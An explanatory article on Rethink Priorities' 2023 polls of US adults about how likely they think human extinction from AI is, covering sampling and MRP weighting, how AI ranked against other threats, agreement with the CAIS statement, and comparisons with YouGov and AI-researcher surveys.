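# Rethink Priorities' 2023 polls on how likely Americans think human extinction from AI is

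## Who was asked, and how the answers became national estimates

In 2023 the American think tank Rethink Priorities ran two polls about artificial intelligence (AI), and both asked how likely people think it is that AI will cause human extinction. The two results that get most of the attention come from different polls. In a survey of 2,444 US adults on 14 April (the April poll), AI came last of five named threats when respondents had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. In a survey of 2,407 US adults on 2 and 3 June (the June poll), Americans put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15% by the median (the middle answer) or 26% by the mean (the arithmetic average).

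Rethink Priorities is a non-profit that analyzes policy and regularly polls the public. It paid for both polls itself, and it does not poll on behalf of candidates or parties. Jamie Elsey and David Moss wrote both reports. In the April report, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), they suggested that the estimates could inform policy making and advocacy on reducing AI risk.

### What prompted the polls

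In March 2023, an open letter signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders called on AI researchers to pause the development of certain large systems for at least six months. Within days, the polling company YouGov surveyed 20,810 US adults on the subject. It asked first whether AI would overtake human intelligence, then about the pause, and last how concerned people were that AI would end the human race. The pause question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After critics on social media and in the press objected to the survey, YouGov ran a second one on 7–11 April with 1,000 adult citizens. This time YouGov asked about the pause after the extinction questions, listed eight other threats alongside AI, and let respondents answer that extinction by AI was impossible.

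Concern about AI ending the human race hardly changed between the first survey and the second. In the first, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned; in the second, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. AI ranked fifth of the nine threats by concern. On a separate question about likelihood, 17% thought it very likely that AI would end humanity and 27% thought it somewhat likely.

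In the second survey, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. A few questions later, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about extinction from AI alone, although this can't be more probable than extinction from all causes combined. YouGov attributed the discrepancy to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general claim that contains it. The discrepancy is relevant to all polling of this kind.

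Elsey and Moss had two complaints of their own. The first was that "concerned" is ambiguous, because a respondent might be reporting how probable they think the outcome is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture of these. Somebody who thinks extinction by AI is very improbable could still answer "very concerned" because extinction would be very bad. The second was that the likelihood question had no time limit, so a respondent could answer "very likely" with the distant future in mind.

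Rethink Priorities tried to fix these faults in its April poll. It asked separately how much people worry about AI in daily life and how likely they think extinction is, with the second question asked for both the next 10 years and the next 50. Respondents still answered in words, such as "not at all likely" or "moderately likely". Rethink Priorities also reworded the question on the pause, referring to "some" technology leaders where YouGov had mentioned more than 1,000, and adding that other leaders disagreed. Support was 51%, compared with 57% to 61% for YouGov's three wordings.

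Rethink Priorities ran the June poll to find out whether the public agreed with a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, had published at the end of May. The statement placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to give the likelihood of extinction as a percentage instead of on a verbal scale. They also asked three other questions about AI, which they kept for private analysis.

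### Recruitment

Both samples came from Prolific, an online platform where people sign up to take part in studies for pay. Survey researchers call this an opt-in sample, as opposed to one drawn at random from the population. Any Prolific user registered as an adult living in the United States could take part. Elsey and Moss set no quotas, so recruitment did not ensure that the proportions of men and women, or of graduates and non-graduates, matched the national ones.

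People browsing the platform saw only the title "A survey about current attitudes" and learned the subject after opening the survey. This was sensible, since a title mentioning AI would have attracted people already interested in it. The April survey paid £0.75 for about five minutes and the June survey £0.60 for about four, or £9 an hour in both cases.

Each questionnaire contained two attention checks, one at the start and one towards the end, hidden among ordinary demographic questions. Respondents had to pass both. In April, 2,523 people entered the survey and 2,444 remained after the checks and other exclusions, a loss of 3%. In June, 2,503 entered and 2,407 remained, a loss of 4%. *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), by the pollster Gary Langer, reports that a panel company's sales representative quoted him a typical removal rate of 3%, while his own firm had seen rates of 15% or more elsewhere.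 A low rate alone doesn't show whether respondents were careful or the checks were lenient.

This section uses 14 April as the date of the April poll because Elsey and Moss give that date throughout the PDF of their report, dated 22 May, including in the formal disclosure of fieldwork dates. The version Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives 14 April in the summary but 21 April in the section on worry and the description of methods.

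### From the sample to the country

A Prolific sample drawn without quotas will not match the US population. *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a survey-methods paper that also recruited from Prolific without quotas for age, politics or education, describes its 1,201 respondents as probably skewed towards the young, the left-leaning and the highly educated. To correct for such skews, Elsey and Moss used a two-step method called multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP).

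Take an invented sample in which 70% of the respondents are younger and 30% older. Of the younger people 30% call extinction from AI likely, and of the older people 10%. The raw result is

0.70 × 30% + 0.30 × 10% = 24%.

Now suppose that the population is 45% younger and 55% older. Poststratification keeps the two groups' answers and swaps in the population's shares:

0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 10% = 19%.

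Nobody has changed their mind, but the older group now counts for as much as it does in the country.

This is enough when there are only two groups. Real polls have to correct for many traits at once, and the number of groups, which statisticians call cells, grows quickly. Fifty states and the District of Columbia, two sexes, six age brackets and four levels of education would make 51 × 2 × 6 × 4 = 2,448 cells, about one for every respondent in the April poll. Most cells would hold one person or nobody, too few for a useful average.

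The multilevel regression deals with this. It estimates how answers vary with each trait across the whole sample, and then lets cells with few respondents lean on the rest. Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella (2025), in *Making Online Polls More Accurate*, express the idea in a simplified formula for a single cell:

estimate = (cell average + δ × overall average) / (1 + δ),

where δ is the variance of answers within the cell, divided by the number of respondents in it times the variance between cells. The fewer the respondents, the larger δ becomes and the harder the overall average pulls.

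Suppose the overall average is 20%, the variance within the cell is 0.25 and the variance between cells is 0.01. If two of the four people in a cell call extinction likely, the cell's own average is 50%, δ is 6.25, and the estimate is pulled down to about 24%. If 200 of 400 people do so, δ is only 0.0625 and the estimate is about 48%. The larger cell's estimate stays closer to its own average because 400 people are much stronger evidence than four that their group is unusual.

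Elsey and Moss fitted the same model to both polls. It used age, sex, race, education, household income, party affiliation, region and state, along with each state's Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote. It also allowed the effect of education to differ by age and the effect of race to differ by sex. They took the number of adults with each combination of traits from the Census Bureau's 2020 American Community Survey. That survey does not record party affiliation, so they used a second regression, on data from the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, to estimate how each demographic group divides between the parties. The extra step was worth taking because, according to Arletti and colleagues, the choice of traits matters more than the choice of model, and party is among the useful traits most often missing from census tables.

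Every percentage in the two reports is therefore an estimate for US adults, not a raw share of respondents. Each estimate has its own 95% interval from the model, rather than a single margin of error for the whole poll. The intervals cover only the uncertainty that the model accounts for.

### What weighting can't repair

MRP relies on the strong assumption that people who joined Prolific answer like people in the same cell who did not. Suppose that, in the invented poll, 10% of the older people on the panel call extinction likely, but 20% of all older people do. The true national figure is then 0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 20% = 24.5%. The raw sample's 24% was nearly right by luck, and the correction to 19% made the estimate worse because it gave more weight to older respondents who were untypical of their age group. Enns and Marshall (2026) make the same point in *Probability-Based Samples Can No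 Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, using the example of less-educated respondents who are unusually interested in politics.

Elsey and Moss knew about the problem and tested one version of it. About 7% of US adults never used the internet in 2021, and an online poll can't reach them. Elsey and Moss couldn't include internet use in the MRP model, so they asked respondents how often they went online and built an alternative set of weights that included the answers. The estimates hardly changed in either poll. Where infrequent users differed from other respondents in April, they tended to be more concerned about AI. Elsey and Moss added that people who are never online would have to hold extreme views to shift the totals. Even if that 7% differed from everyone else by 50 percentage points, the national figure would move by only 3.5 points.

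However, most Americans who use the internet every day have never joined a paid survey panel, and weighting for internet use cannot show how they would have answered. Elsey and Moss acknowledged that "it is not possible to correct for all possible sampling biases".

Benchmark studies of online samples give some idea of how large the remaining error is likely to be. The closest in time to the two polls is Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, which used surveys from the summer of 2021. Pew put the same questions to nearly 30,000 adults in six online samples and compared the answers with 28 figures from government data. Newer work has also found more careless answering in opt-in samples. *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels* (Raynes and Marlar, 2026) counted signs of carelessness, such as racing through a page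 or ticking the same box all the way down. Respondents from seven opt-in vendors averaged 1.9 signs each, against 0.7 in the randomly recruited panel of Gallup, the polling company where both researchers work. Those were raw data with no exclusions, so a poll that removes people who fail attention checks should do better.

Opt-in sources also differ a good deal from one another. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, a comparison covering 13,053 people, found that samples with demographic quotas resembled the population more closely, but their respondents often answered less attentively. It also found that two early attention checks improved the answers without making the sample less representative. Rethink Priorities set no quotas but did use attention checks, only one of which came early. That design favours careful answers over a balanced sample and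 relies on MRP to correct the imbalance. Langer cites eight studies in which adjustments of this general kind did not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate.

Random sampling is no longer a safe alternative. Enns and Marshall put current response rates for the most rigorous random samples at between 1.6% and 3.4%, and argue that the few people who reply are unlikely to be typical of those who don't. They work for Verasight, a firm that sells both kinds of sample. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), who take the other side in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, work for NORC, a research organisation that runs a randomly recruited panel. Both sides therefore have a financial interest in the dispute. Enns and Marshall fairly object that the opt-in samples in Pew's benchmark study used only simple quotas on education, race and gender, when better methods exist, such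 as MRP with a long list of traits.

The most useful evidence for these two polls comes from *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), which compares answers to the same questionnaire, given in late 2024, from 1,510 Americans on Prolific and 1,099 in a sample from Ipsos and other panels, balanced to match the census. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items. Among Prolific respondents, 64% had held a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample. Prolific respondents also saw AI as less of a threat, even after controls for demographic differences. The traits in the study's model, including age, income, politics and experience with AI, did not explain this gap. Together they predicted that Prolific respondents would see AI as more of a threat, so reweighting by such traits would not have closed the gap.

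If the same held in 2023, Rethink Priorities' estimates of how likely Americans think extinction from AI is would be too low, which fits the greater concern among infrequent internet users in April. This inference is weak because Pauketat and colleagues measured a general sense of threat rather than the probability of extinction, and collected their data a year and a half after the June poll. The Ipsos sample was also recruited from commercial online panels, so it is better balanced but can't be assumed to show what the whole population thinks. The opt-in problem also can't explain why Rethink Priorities and YouGov got different answers in the same month, since YouGov's respondents came from an opt-in panel too.

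## How AI ranked against nuclear war, climate change and other threats

In the April poll, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to pick one threat from a list. A reader of the report later quoted the question as "Which of the following do you think is most likely to cause human extinction?" An estimated 42% of US adults chose nuclear war, 27% climate change, 9% asteroid impact, 8% pandemics and 4% AI. About 10% chose none of these five.

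The 27% and 9% figures have a weaker source than the others. They come from a table that the same reader posted in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, while the percentages for nuclear war, pandemics and AI are in the summary of Rethink Priorities' report. Both figures fit the order that Elsey and Moss describe in the text, and Elsey discussed the table without correcting it.

The parties disagreed most about climate change, which Democrats chose far more often than Republicans did, with independents in between. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose nuclear war. An estimated 6% of Republicans named AI, compared with 3% of Democrats. Men differed from women in much the same way as Republicans differed from Democrats.

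Respondents could choose only one threat, and Elsey and Moss thought that some Republicans who passed over climate change had chosen AI instead. The 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats who named AI therefore don't show that Republicans were twice as likely to believe in extinction from AI. If 40% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans had chosen climate change, for example, AI's share of the remaining choices would have been 5% among Democrats and about 7% among Republicans. Liberals and conservatives also differed little at the time when asked about AI on its own. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023, although the figure for liberals had risen to 61% by 2026.

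Elsey suggested another explanation in the forum comments. Some people may have picked what they felt everyone should be worrying about at the moment, or what a "good person" on their side would pick, without thinking hard about which threat was most likely to kill everyone.

### What a single choice leaves out

The reader had posted the table to show how far the public was from forecasters, who ranked AI first among the threats while the public ranked it last. The table compared the April shares with forecasts from Metaculus, a website where users estimate the probability of future events: 31% for nuclear war, 7% for climate change, 14% for natural pandemics, 28% for engineered pandemics and 46% for AI. For asteroids, the reader used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of roughly zero.

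Elsey asked whether the Metaculus figures showed how often forecasters picked each risk as the most likely one. The forecasters had instead answered questions of the form "if a global catastrophe occurs, will it be due to X?" Elsey replied that the raw numbers were not comparable, partly because a catastrophe might not cause extinction.

A more basic problem is that the share of people who name a threat differs from the probability they assign to it. If every American thought that nuclear war had a 47% chance of being the cause of extinction and AI a 46% chance, nobody would name AI in the April poll. The Metaculus figures also add up to 126%, while the shares in a single-choice question can't total more than 100%.

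Elsey thought the difference between the two rankings might still be meaningful. But he cautioned that AI could be few people's first choice and many people's second, which a poll that records only first choices would not show.

Here is an extreme case. Of 100 people, 4 put AI first and the other 96 put it second. AI's average rank is

(4 × 1 + 96 × 2) / 100 = 1.96.

Nuclear war keeps its 42 first places. The 4 people who put AI first can put nuclear war second. The remaining 54 have some other threat first and AI second, so nuclear war can't be higher than third for them. Its average rank is at best

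(42 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 54 × 3) / 100 = 2.12.

AI would have the best average rank of any threat, even though only 4% named it first.

Nobody in the April poll rated or ranked all the threats, so its results can't rule this out. For the same reason, they don't support the claim that Americans think AI is less likely than a pandemic to cause extinction. They do support the narrower claim that fewer Americans would name AI than a pandemic as the single most likely cause.

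The question also had no time limit and didn't measure how likely people thought their chosen threat was. Someone who considered extinction almost impossible could pick nuclear war, and so could someone who expected extinction within a decade. On a separate question in the same poll, Elsey and Moss estimated that 22% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. Since only 4% named AI as the most likely cause, at least 18% must have considered extinction from AI that likely and still named something else.

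Some evidence suggests that AI ranks low even when people rate every threat. In April 2023, YouGov asked about nine threats one at a time, and 44% of respondents called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. Only a global inability to have children and an alien invasion ranked lower. But ratings also depend on the survey in which the question appears. Climate change ranked above AI's 44% in that survey, but when YouGov later asked about extinction in a survey devoted to climate change, only a quarter of Americans called it likely.

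### Polls that allowed three answers

If opinion resembled the extreme case, almost everyone would mention AI when allowed to name more than one threat. YouGov has asked Americans to select up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Its list of eleven named threats was longer than the April poll's and included solar flares, the bees dying out and a zombie apocalypse.

In August 2025, 16% of the 1,128 adult citizens surveyed for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) selected "robots / artificial intelligence", which ranked fifth behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), pandemics (26%) and asteroids (22%). Six weeks later, 12% of the 1,101 adult citizens surveyed for YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) selected AI, which fell to seventh, behind earthquakes and similar disasters (15%) and a religious apocalypse (14%).

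The fall from 16% to 12% is about as large as sampling error alone could produce. Question order may also have contributed. In the September results, the extinction question follows ten others about God, the Bible and the end of the world. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just been thinking about the apocalypse in religious terms.

More than eight in ten Americans therefore left AI out of their answers in both surveys, though many of them could have added it. In August, people who named any threat named 2.3 on average. This rules out anything close to the extreme case, at least for 2025, but Elsey's underlying point holds up reasonably well. AI's share was four times as large in August as in the April poll, while nuclear war's rose only from 42% to 55%. Even allowing for the two years between the polls, the different panels and the longer list, people seem to add AI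 to their answer more often than they start with it. Pandemics show the same pattern, as they were a point behind asteroids in the April poll and ahead of them in both YouGov surveys.

The party difference over AI was less consistent. In August, YouGov found that 18% of Republicans, 12% of Democrats and 18% of independents selected AI. In September, 9% of Republicans, 9% of Democrats and 17% of independents did. The parties remained just as divided over climate change, which 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans selected in August.

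A list can also suggest threats that people wouldn't have thought of themselves. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) avoided this by giving respondents three blank spaces and asking what would be most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. They recruited through Prolific again, this time in Great Britain, and kept 1,452 respondents after quality checks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the results by hand. After weighting, they estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids with 25%.

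In Britain, cosmic events ranked well ahead of AI even when the question was limited to the next 100 years. This suggests that the lack of a time limit in the April poll was not the only reason asteroids ranked above AI there.

For comparison, Elsey and Moss used a YouGov (2023) poll that asked Britons to choose up to three causes from a list. In that poll, 17% chose AI, up from 7% in February 2022 and 5% in 2016. People named climate change more often when filling in blanks than when choosing from a list, which is unsurprising because nearly all of the 2024 respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's typically gave about two. That makes it more striking that people named AI less often. Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, which they call speculative. People may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible when they see it on a list, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear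 of looking silly. The two polls were also a year apart and used different panels, so some of the difference may be unrelated to the format.

The 17% is easy to mistake for an American figure because it dates from the same few weeks as the June poll, and because Elsey and Moss introduce it in their 2024 report directly after their own US results, without naming the country. For Americans answering without a list, they cite a figure of about 7% from the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to communicate these risks.

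| Threat | April poll: US, one choice | YouGov, Aug 2025: US, up to three | YouGov, Sept 2025: US, up to three | YouGov, 2023: Britain, up to three | Elsey and Moss, 2024: Britain, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 42% | 55% | 51% | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 27% | 34% | 35% | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 8% | 26% | 26% | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroid | 9% | 22% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 4% | 16% | 12% | 17% | 9% |

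The British survey found a pattern similar to the Republican result. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to mention AI, even though the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. Elsey and Moss advise caution about this finding, but suggest that Reform voters might have had a slot left for AI because so few of them used one on climate change.

### Agreement with the CAIS statement

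In June, seven weeks after the April poll, Rethink Priorities asked US adults about the CAIS statement, which called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside" other dangers to society as a whole, with nuclear war and pandemics as its two examples. Americans had ranked both of these threats above AI in April. An estimated 59% agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Elsey and Moss also asked whether people supported or opposed the statement, varying which version came first, and found similar results, with 58% in support and 22% opposed. Disagreement was highest among people aged 18 to 24, but a majority in every age group supported the statement.

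If opinion did not change between the two polls, at least 55% of adults would both agree with the statement and name something other than AI as the most likely cause of extinction. These answers are consistent, because people can agree that AI should be a global priority while holding many other priorities, whereas the April question let them choose only one cause. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% from nuclear war and 5% from AI should pick nuclear war in April, and can sensibly want governments to work on both.

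Opinion probably changed little in those seven weeks. In the April report, 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life, compared with 68% in June.

The 59% who agreed with the statement may have taken "alongside" to mean that AI is exactly as important as nuclear war, that it is roughly the same kind of problem, or only that it should be somewhere on the list. Rethink Priorities also cautions that agreeing with the statement is different from supporting specific policies that would make AI a comparable priority. Conversely, someone could reject the comparison with nuclear war and still want AI regulated.

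### Why some people disagreed

Rethink Priorities followed up with a survey of 1,101 Prolific respondents who had not taken part in its earlier polls on AI. It asked whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and then asked them to explain their answer in their own words. Rethink Priorities published the results in August 2023 as *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. About 31% disagreed, and David Moss and his colleague Lance Bush sorted these 342 people's explanations into themes, sometimes placing one explanation under several.

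Among those who disagreed, the most common objection was that other problems mattered more (36%), followed by outright denial that AI would cause extinction (23.4%) and the view that AI was not a threat yet (21.6%). The most frequent pairing of objections was "not yet" with "other priorities" (7.9%). Smaller groups thought that humans would always control AI (8.8%), pointed to its benefits (8.8%) or considered it incapable of causing extinction (5%). Only 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

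These percentages are all shares of the people who disagreed. The 23.4% who denied that AI would cause extinction were about 80 people, or 7% of everyone surveyed. Others may have believed the same without giving it as their reason. The sample was unweighted, so the figures apply only to the respondents.

The wording of the statement probably accounts for part of the 36%. It compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people attacked that comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. Some who denied that AI would cause extinction still wanted it monitored, or were worried about governments using it against their own citizens.

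Those who answered "not yet" often treated that as reason enough not to worry. One couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. Rethink Priorities thought readers concerned about AI safety might be surprised by how many people concluded that they needn't worry about AI now because it is harmless now. That conclusion also requires assuming that AI won't become dangerous soon or that there will be time to react if it does, but few respondents stated either assumption. They may have held such beliefs without writing them down, or they may have come up with their reasons afterwards to explain a reaction they had already had.

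Respondents younger than the median age of 30 were much more likely than older ones to raise other priorities as an objection (43.3% against 27.8%). If age had no effect, chance would produce a gap this wide only about three times in a thousand. But Moss had compared several groups without predicting a result for any of them, which makes a fluke more likely, and he recommended repeating the test on a larger sample. Older respondents were somewhat more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (28.4% against 19.1%).

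The 2025 polls show the same pattern. In August, YouGov found that 49% of adults under 30 selected climate change as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group also selected AI more often (21% compared with 11%), but that gap had shrunk to two points in YouGov's September poll.

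## How likely people said extinction from AI was

In the April poll, Elsey and Moss asked people how likely extinction from AI was, using a verbal scale whose lowest options were "not at all likely" and "only slightly likely". An estimated 9% of US adults thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50. "Not at all likely" was the most common answer for both periods, and the older people were, the more inclined they were to give it.

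Most people who doubted that AI would cause extinction still thought it might well become more intelligent than people. In the same poll, 67% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that this would eventually happen. At least 45% of adults must therefore have thought so without considering extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years.

In its June report, Rethink Priorities wrote that 66% of adults had answered "not at all likely" in April, but did not say whether this was for the next 10 years or the next 50. The figure is consistent with the results for either period. For 10 years, 91% of adults chose "not at all likely" or "only slightly likely", so 66% for the first would leave 25% for the second. For 50 years, 78% chose one of the two, which would leave 12% for "only slightly likely".

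The 66% more plausibly refers to the 10-year period. The shares would then fall steadily, from 66% for the lowest option to 25% for "only slightly likely" and 9% for everything higher. If it referred to the 50-year period, only about half as many people would have chosen "only slightly likely" as chose the options above it. The April report also describes the two lowest options together as the majority answer for both periods, which would be odd if two thirds had chosen the very lowest each time. If this inference is right, the 66% is a poor baseline for the June poll, which asked about the next 77 years.

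### Guesses about other people

Elsey and Moss thought some respondents might misreport their views to look sensible, either playing down their fears to avoid seeming unhinged or exaggerating them to avoid seeming naive. They therefore asked respondents to guess what share of the population thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years. People who won't admit to a view may still report honestly how common they think it is.

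An estimated 64% of US adults put the chance of human extinction from AI between 0% and 20%, and the most popular bracket was 0–10%. To estimate the mean and median from the brackets, Elsey and Moss fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0% and 100%. This gave a mean guess of 18% and a median of 13%.

Both figures are above 9%, which could mean that some people hid their own fears. It could also mean that people overestimate how many others expect extinction, or that they struggled with an unfamiliar type of question. Elsey and Moss could not distinguish between these explanations with their data.

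Careless guesses would also raise the mean, because if the true share is 9%, a guess can be at most 9 points too low but up to 91 points too high. The median is less sensitive to such guesses, and it was only 4 points above the 9%.

### The June percentages

In June, Rethink Priorities used numbers instead of words to measure likelihood. It asked people for the probability that the development of AI "will lead to the extinction of humanity by the year 2100", according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls updated until 2024.

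The most common answer (the mode) was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. About 13% of adults would answer exactly zero, with an interval of 11.1% to 14.6%. All these figures are modelled estimates, but the 13% comes from an additional model, so comparing it too closely with the mode is unwise. The mode is best read as the value around which answers cluster most.

Ten invented respondents are enough to produce all three summary figures. Suppose they answer, in percent:

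0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60, 83.

The mode is 1, because two people gave that answer and no other answer occurs twice. The median is 15, halfway between the fifth answer (10) and the sixth (20). The ten answers add up to 260, so the mean is 26.

The three highest answers make up 193 of the 260 points, and the five lowest make up only 17. If the person who answered 83 had said 33, the mean would fall from 26 to 21, but the mode and the median would not change. Answers like these have a skewed distribution, meaning that most are low and a few high ones pull the mean above the median.

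A second invented group has the same median and mean:

12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 15, 16, 20, 50, 90.

In the second group, eight of the ten people roughly agree, putting the chance between 12% and 20%. In the first group, nobody gave an answer between 10% and 20%, and opinion ranged from "no chance" to "very probably". Both groups have a median of 15% and a mean of 26%, so a newspaper that reported only those two figures would miss the difference between them.

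Adding a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, would not help much. It is about 28 points for the first group, and readers who see that alongside the mean of 26% may picture a bell curve, which would put about one person in six below 0%. Rethink Priorities warned that a mean and standard deviation were very unlikely to describe the answers to real polls of this kind well, and advised showing the whole distribution. It also reminded people who communicate about AI risk that many in their audience may start out thinking extinction very unlikely, which is easy to forget after reading that the average American puts it at 26%.

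The 15% median and the April poll, in which only 22% called extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, can both be right. One reason is that someone who puts the chance at 15% could reasonably call it "only slightly likely". Half of the population gave about 15% or less, and many of those somewhat above it might choose the same words. In the first invented group, if only the two people with the highest estimates called extinction moderately likely, the cutoff for that answer would lie somewhere between 50% and 60%.

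Second, the June question covered a longer period. If the risk is the same every year, a 15% chance by 2100 is about 10% over 50 years and 2% over 10 years. Very few people work this out when answering a survey, but anyone who thinks of AI as a distant danger should give a lower answer for a shorter period, as the April respondents did.

### Whether the percentages measure belief

Elsey and Moss did not treat the June answers as considered forecasts. They warned that respondents may not grasp what the probabilities they give imply, and that the answers could depend heavily on the question's wording and the answer options.

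A poll from three months earlier suggests that they were right to worry about the answer options. For *What does the public think about AI?* (2023), Dupont, Wride and colleagues asked 2,052 US adults in March 2023 how likely it was that an advanced AI could cause human extinction within the next hundred years. Around half put it below 1 in 100. AI Impacts notes that the median answer, 1%, was the third-lowest of the six options. Some people may have taken the low options as a hint that tiny probabilities were normal answers.

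The June median was much higher, at 15%, even though the June question covered only the time until 2100, which is less than a hundred years. Dupont and colleagues describe the share who gave at least 10% as "just over a quarter (19%)", which contradicts itself, but either figure is far below the half of adults who gave about 15% or more in June. The two polls also used different samples, so the difference can't be attributed to the answer options alone.

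Karger and colleagues (2023) found an even bigger effect, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cites as an extreme example. College graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Those who first saw example odds for other improbable events gave much lower estimates. Without such examples, many people seem to have little idea how to express a very small risk, and they may choose a number like 5% because it sounds small.

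Rounding has a much weaker effect. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million but answers in whole percentages has to choose between 0% and 1%. An answer of 1% is 10,000 times too high, but even if everyone rounded up like this, the mean would rise by less than one percentage point. The mean of 26% depends mainly on people who gave much higher answers.

Some of those answers may have meant something other than a probability. Psychologists have found that people sometimes say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. If the person who answered 50% in the first invented group meant this, and the pollster left that answer out, the median of the remaining nine would drop from 15% to 10% and the mean from 26% to about 23%. None of the published June questions could show whether people who answered 50% believed the odds were even or had no idea.

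Careless answers would also raise the mean, as with the guesses about other people, because answers picked at random between 0% and 100% average 50%. If one in ten respondents answered this way, their answers would contribute 5 of the mean's 26 percentage points. The attention checks should have removed some of these respondents, but someone can read a question carefully and still have no basis for an answer.

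In the April report, Elsey and Moss raised a related concern about "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot because a pollster asked. The topic was complicated and probably new to most respondents, so Elsey and Moss were already doing qualitative research on how people think about such questions.

There is some evidence that people new to the subject are not firmly committed to the percentages they give. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After about an hour of talk and discussion, nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments gave a higher probability than before, and none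 gave a lower one. The average for these 15 rose by 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the 32 people who had already heard a great deal. The audience had chosen to attend, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Even so, the size of the change in about an hour suggests that the newcomers' first answers were probably not very firm.

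Still, people's answers were related to their other views on AI, which would be hard to explain if everyone had answered at random. In April, people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely also tended to worry more about AI and to support pausing its development, even after Elsey and Moss controlled for demographic traits and other attitudes to AI. These people also tended to support regulation, but that association was not robust. The polls are therefore better evidence of who is more or less worried about extinction than of the exact probability anyone has in mind.

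Rethink Priorities suggested that future research ask people how likely they think several different extinction threats are. If the same respondents also gave a median of 15% for asteroids, the June figure would reflect how people use percentages more than what they think about AI.

### Worry in daily life

Both polls also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects AI could have on them or on society. AI Impacts lists the full results:

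| Level of worry | April poll | June poll |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 44% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% |
| A lot | 7% | 7% |
| Nearly all the time | 1% | 1% |

The first two rows add up to 71% for April, not the 72% in the April report, a difference that rounding could explain.

Rethink Priorities compared the two polls by estimating how often a randomly chosen American in June would be more worried than one chosen at random from the earlier poll. The estimate was 52%, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. Any increase was therefore small, and the estimate was uncertain enough that worry may not have changed or may have fallen slightly.

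Half of Americans put the chance of extinction from AI at 15% or more, but only 8% worried about AI a lot or nearly all the time. One explanation is that the percentages overstate what people believe. Another is that people rarely worry about things that are decades away and out of their control. Elsey and Moss found in April that worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. They suggested that job losses are easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people may dwell on job losses because they can prepare for them. They also said the question about good and harm might capture every kind of concern.

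Neither poll asked how much people worried about other problems, so the share who worried little or not at all about AI (68%) could be typical of most public issues.

### How specialists answered

AI researchers gave lower probabilities than the public. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked 1,321 of these researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The answers were skewed in the same direction as the public's, but more strongly, with a mean more than three times the median.

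The researchers' question was broader than the June one, since it included disempowerment and had no time limit. Both should have raised their answers, so the wording probably doesn't explain why their median was 5% and the public's was 15%. When Grace and colleagues asked another 655 researchers about only the next 100 years, the median was still 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

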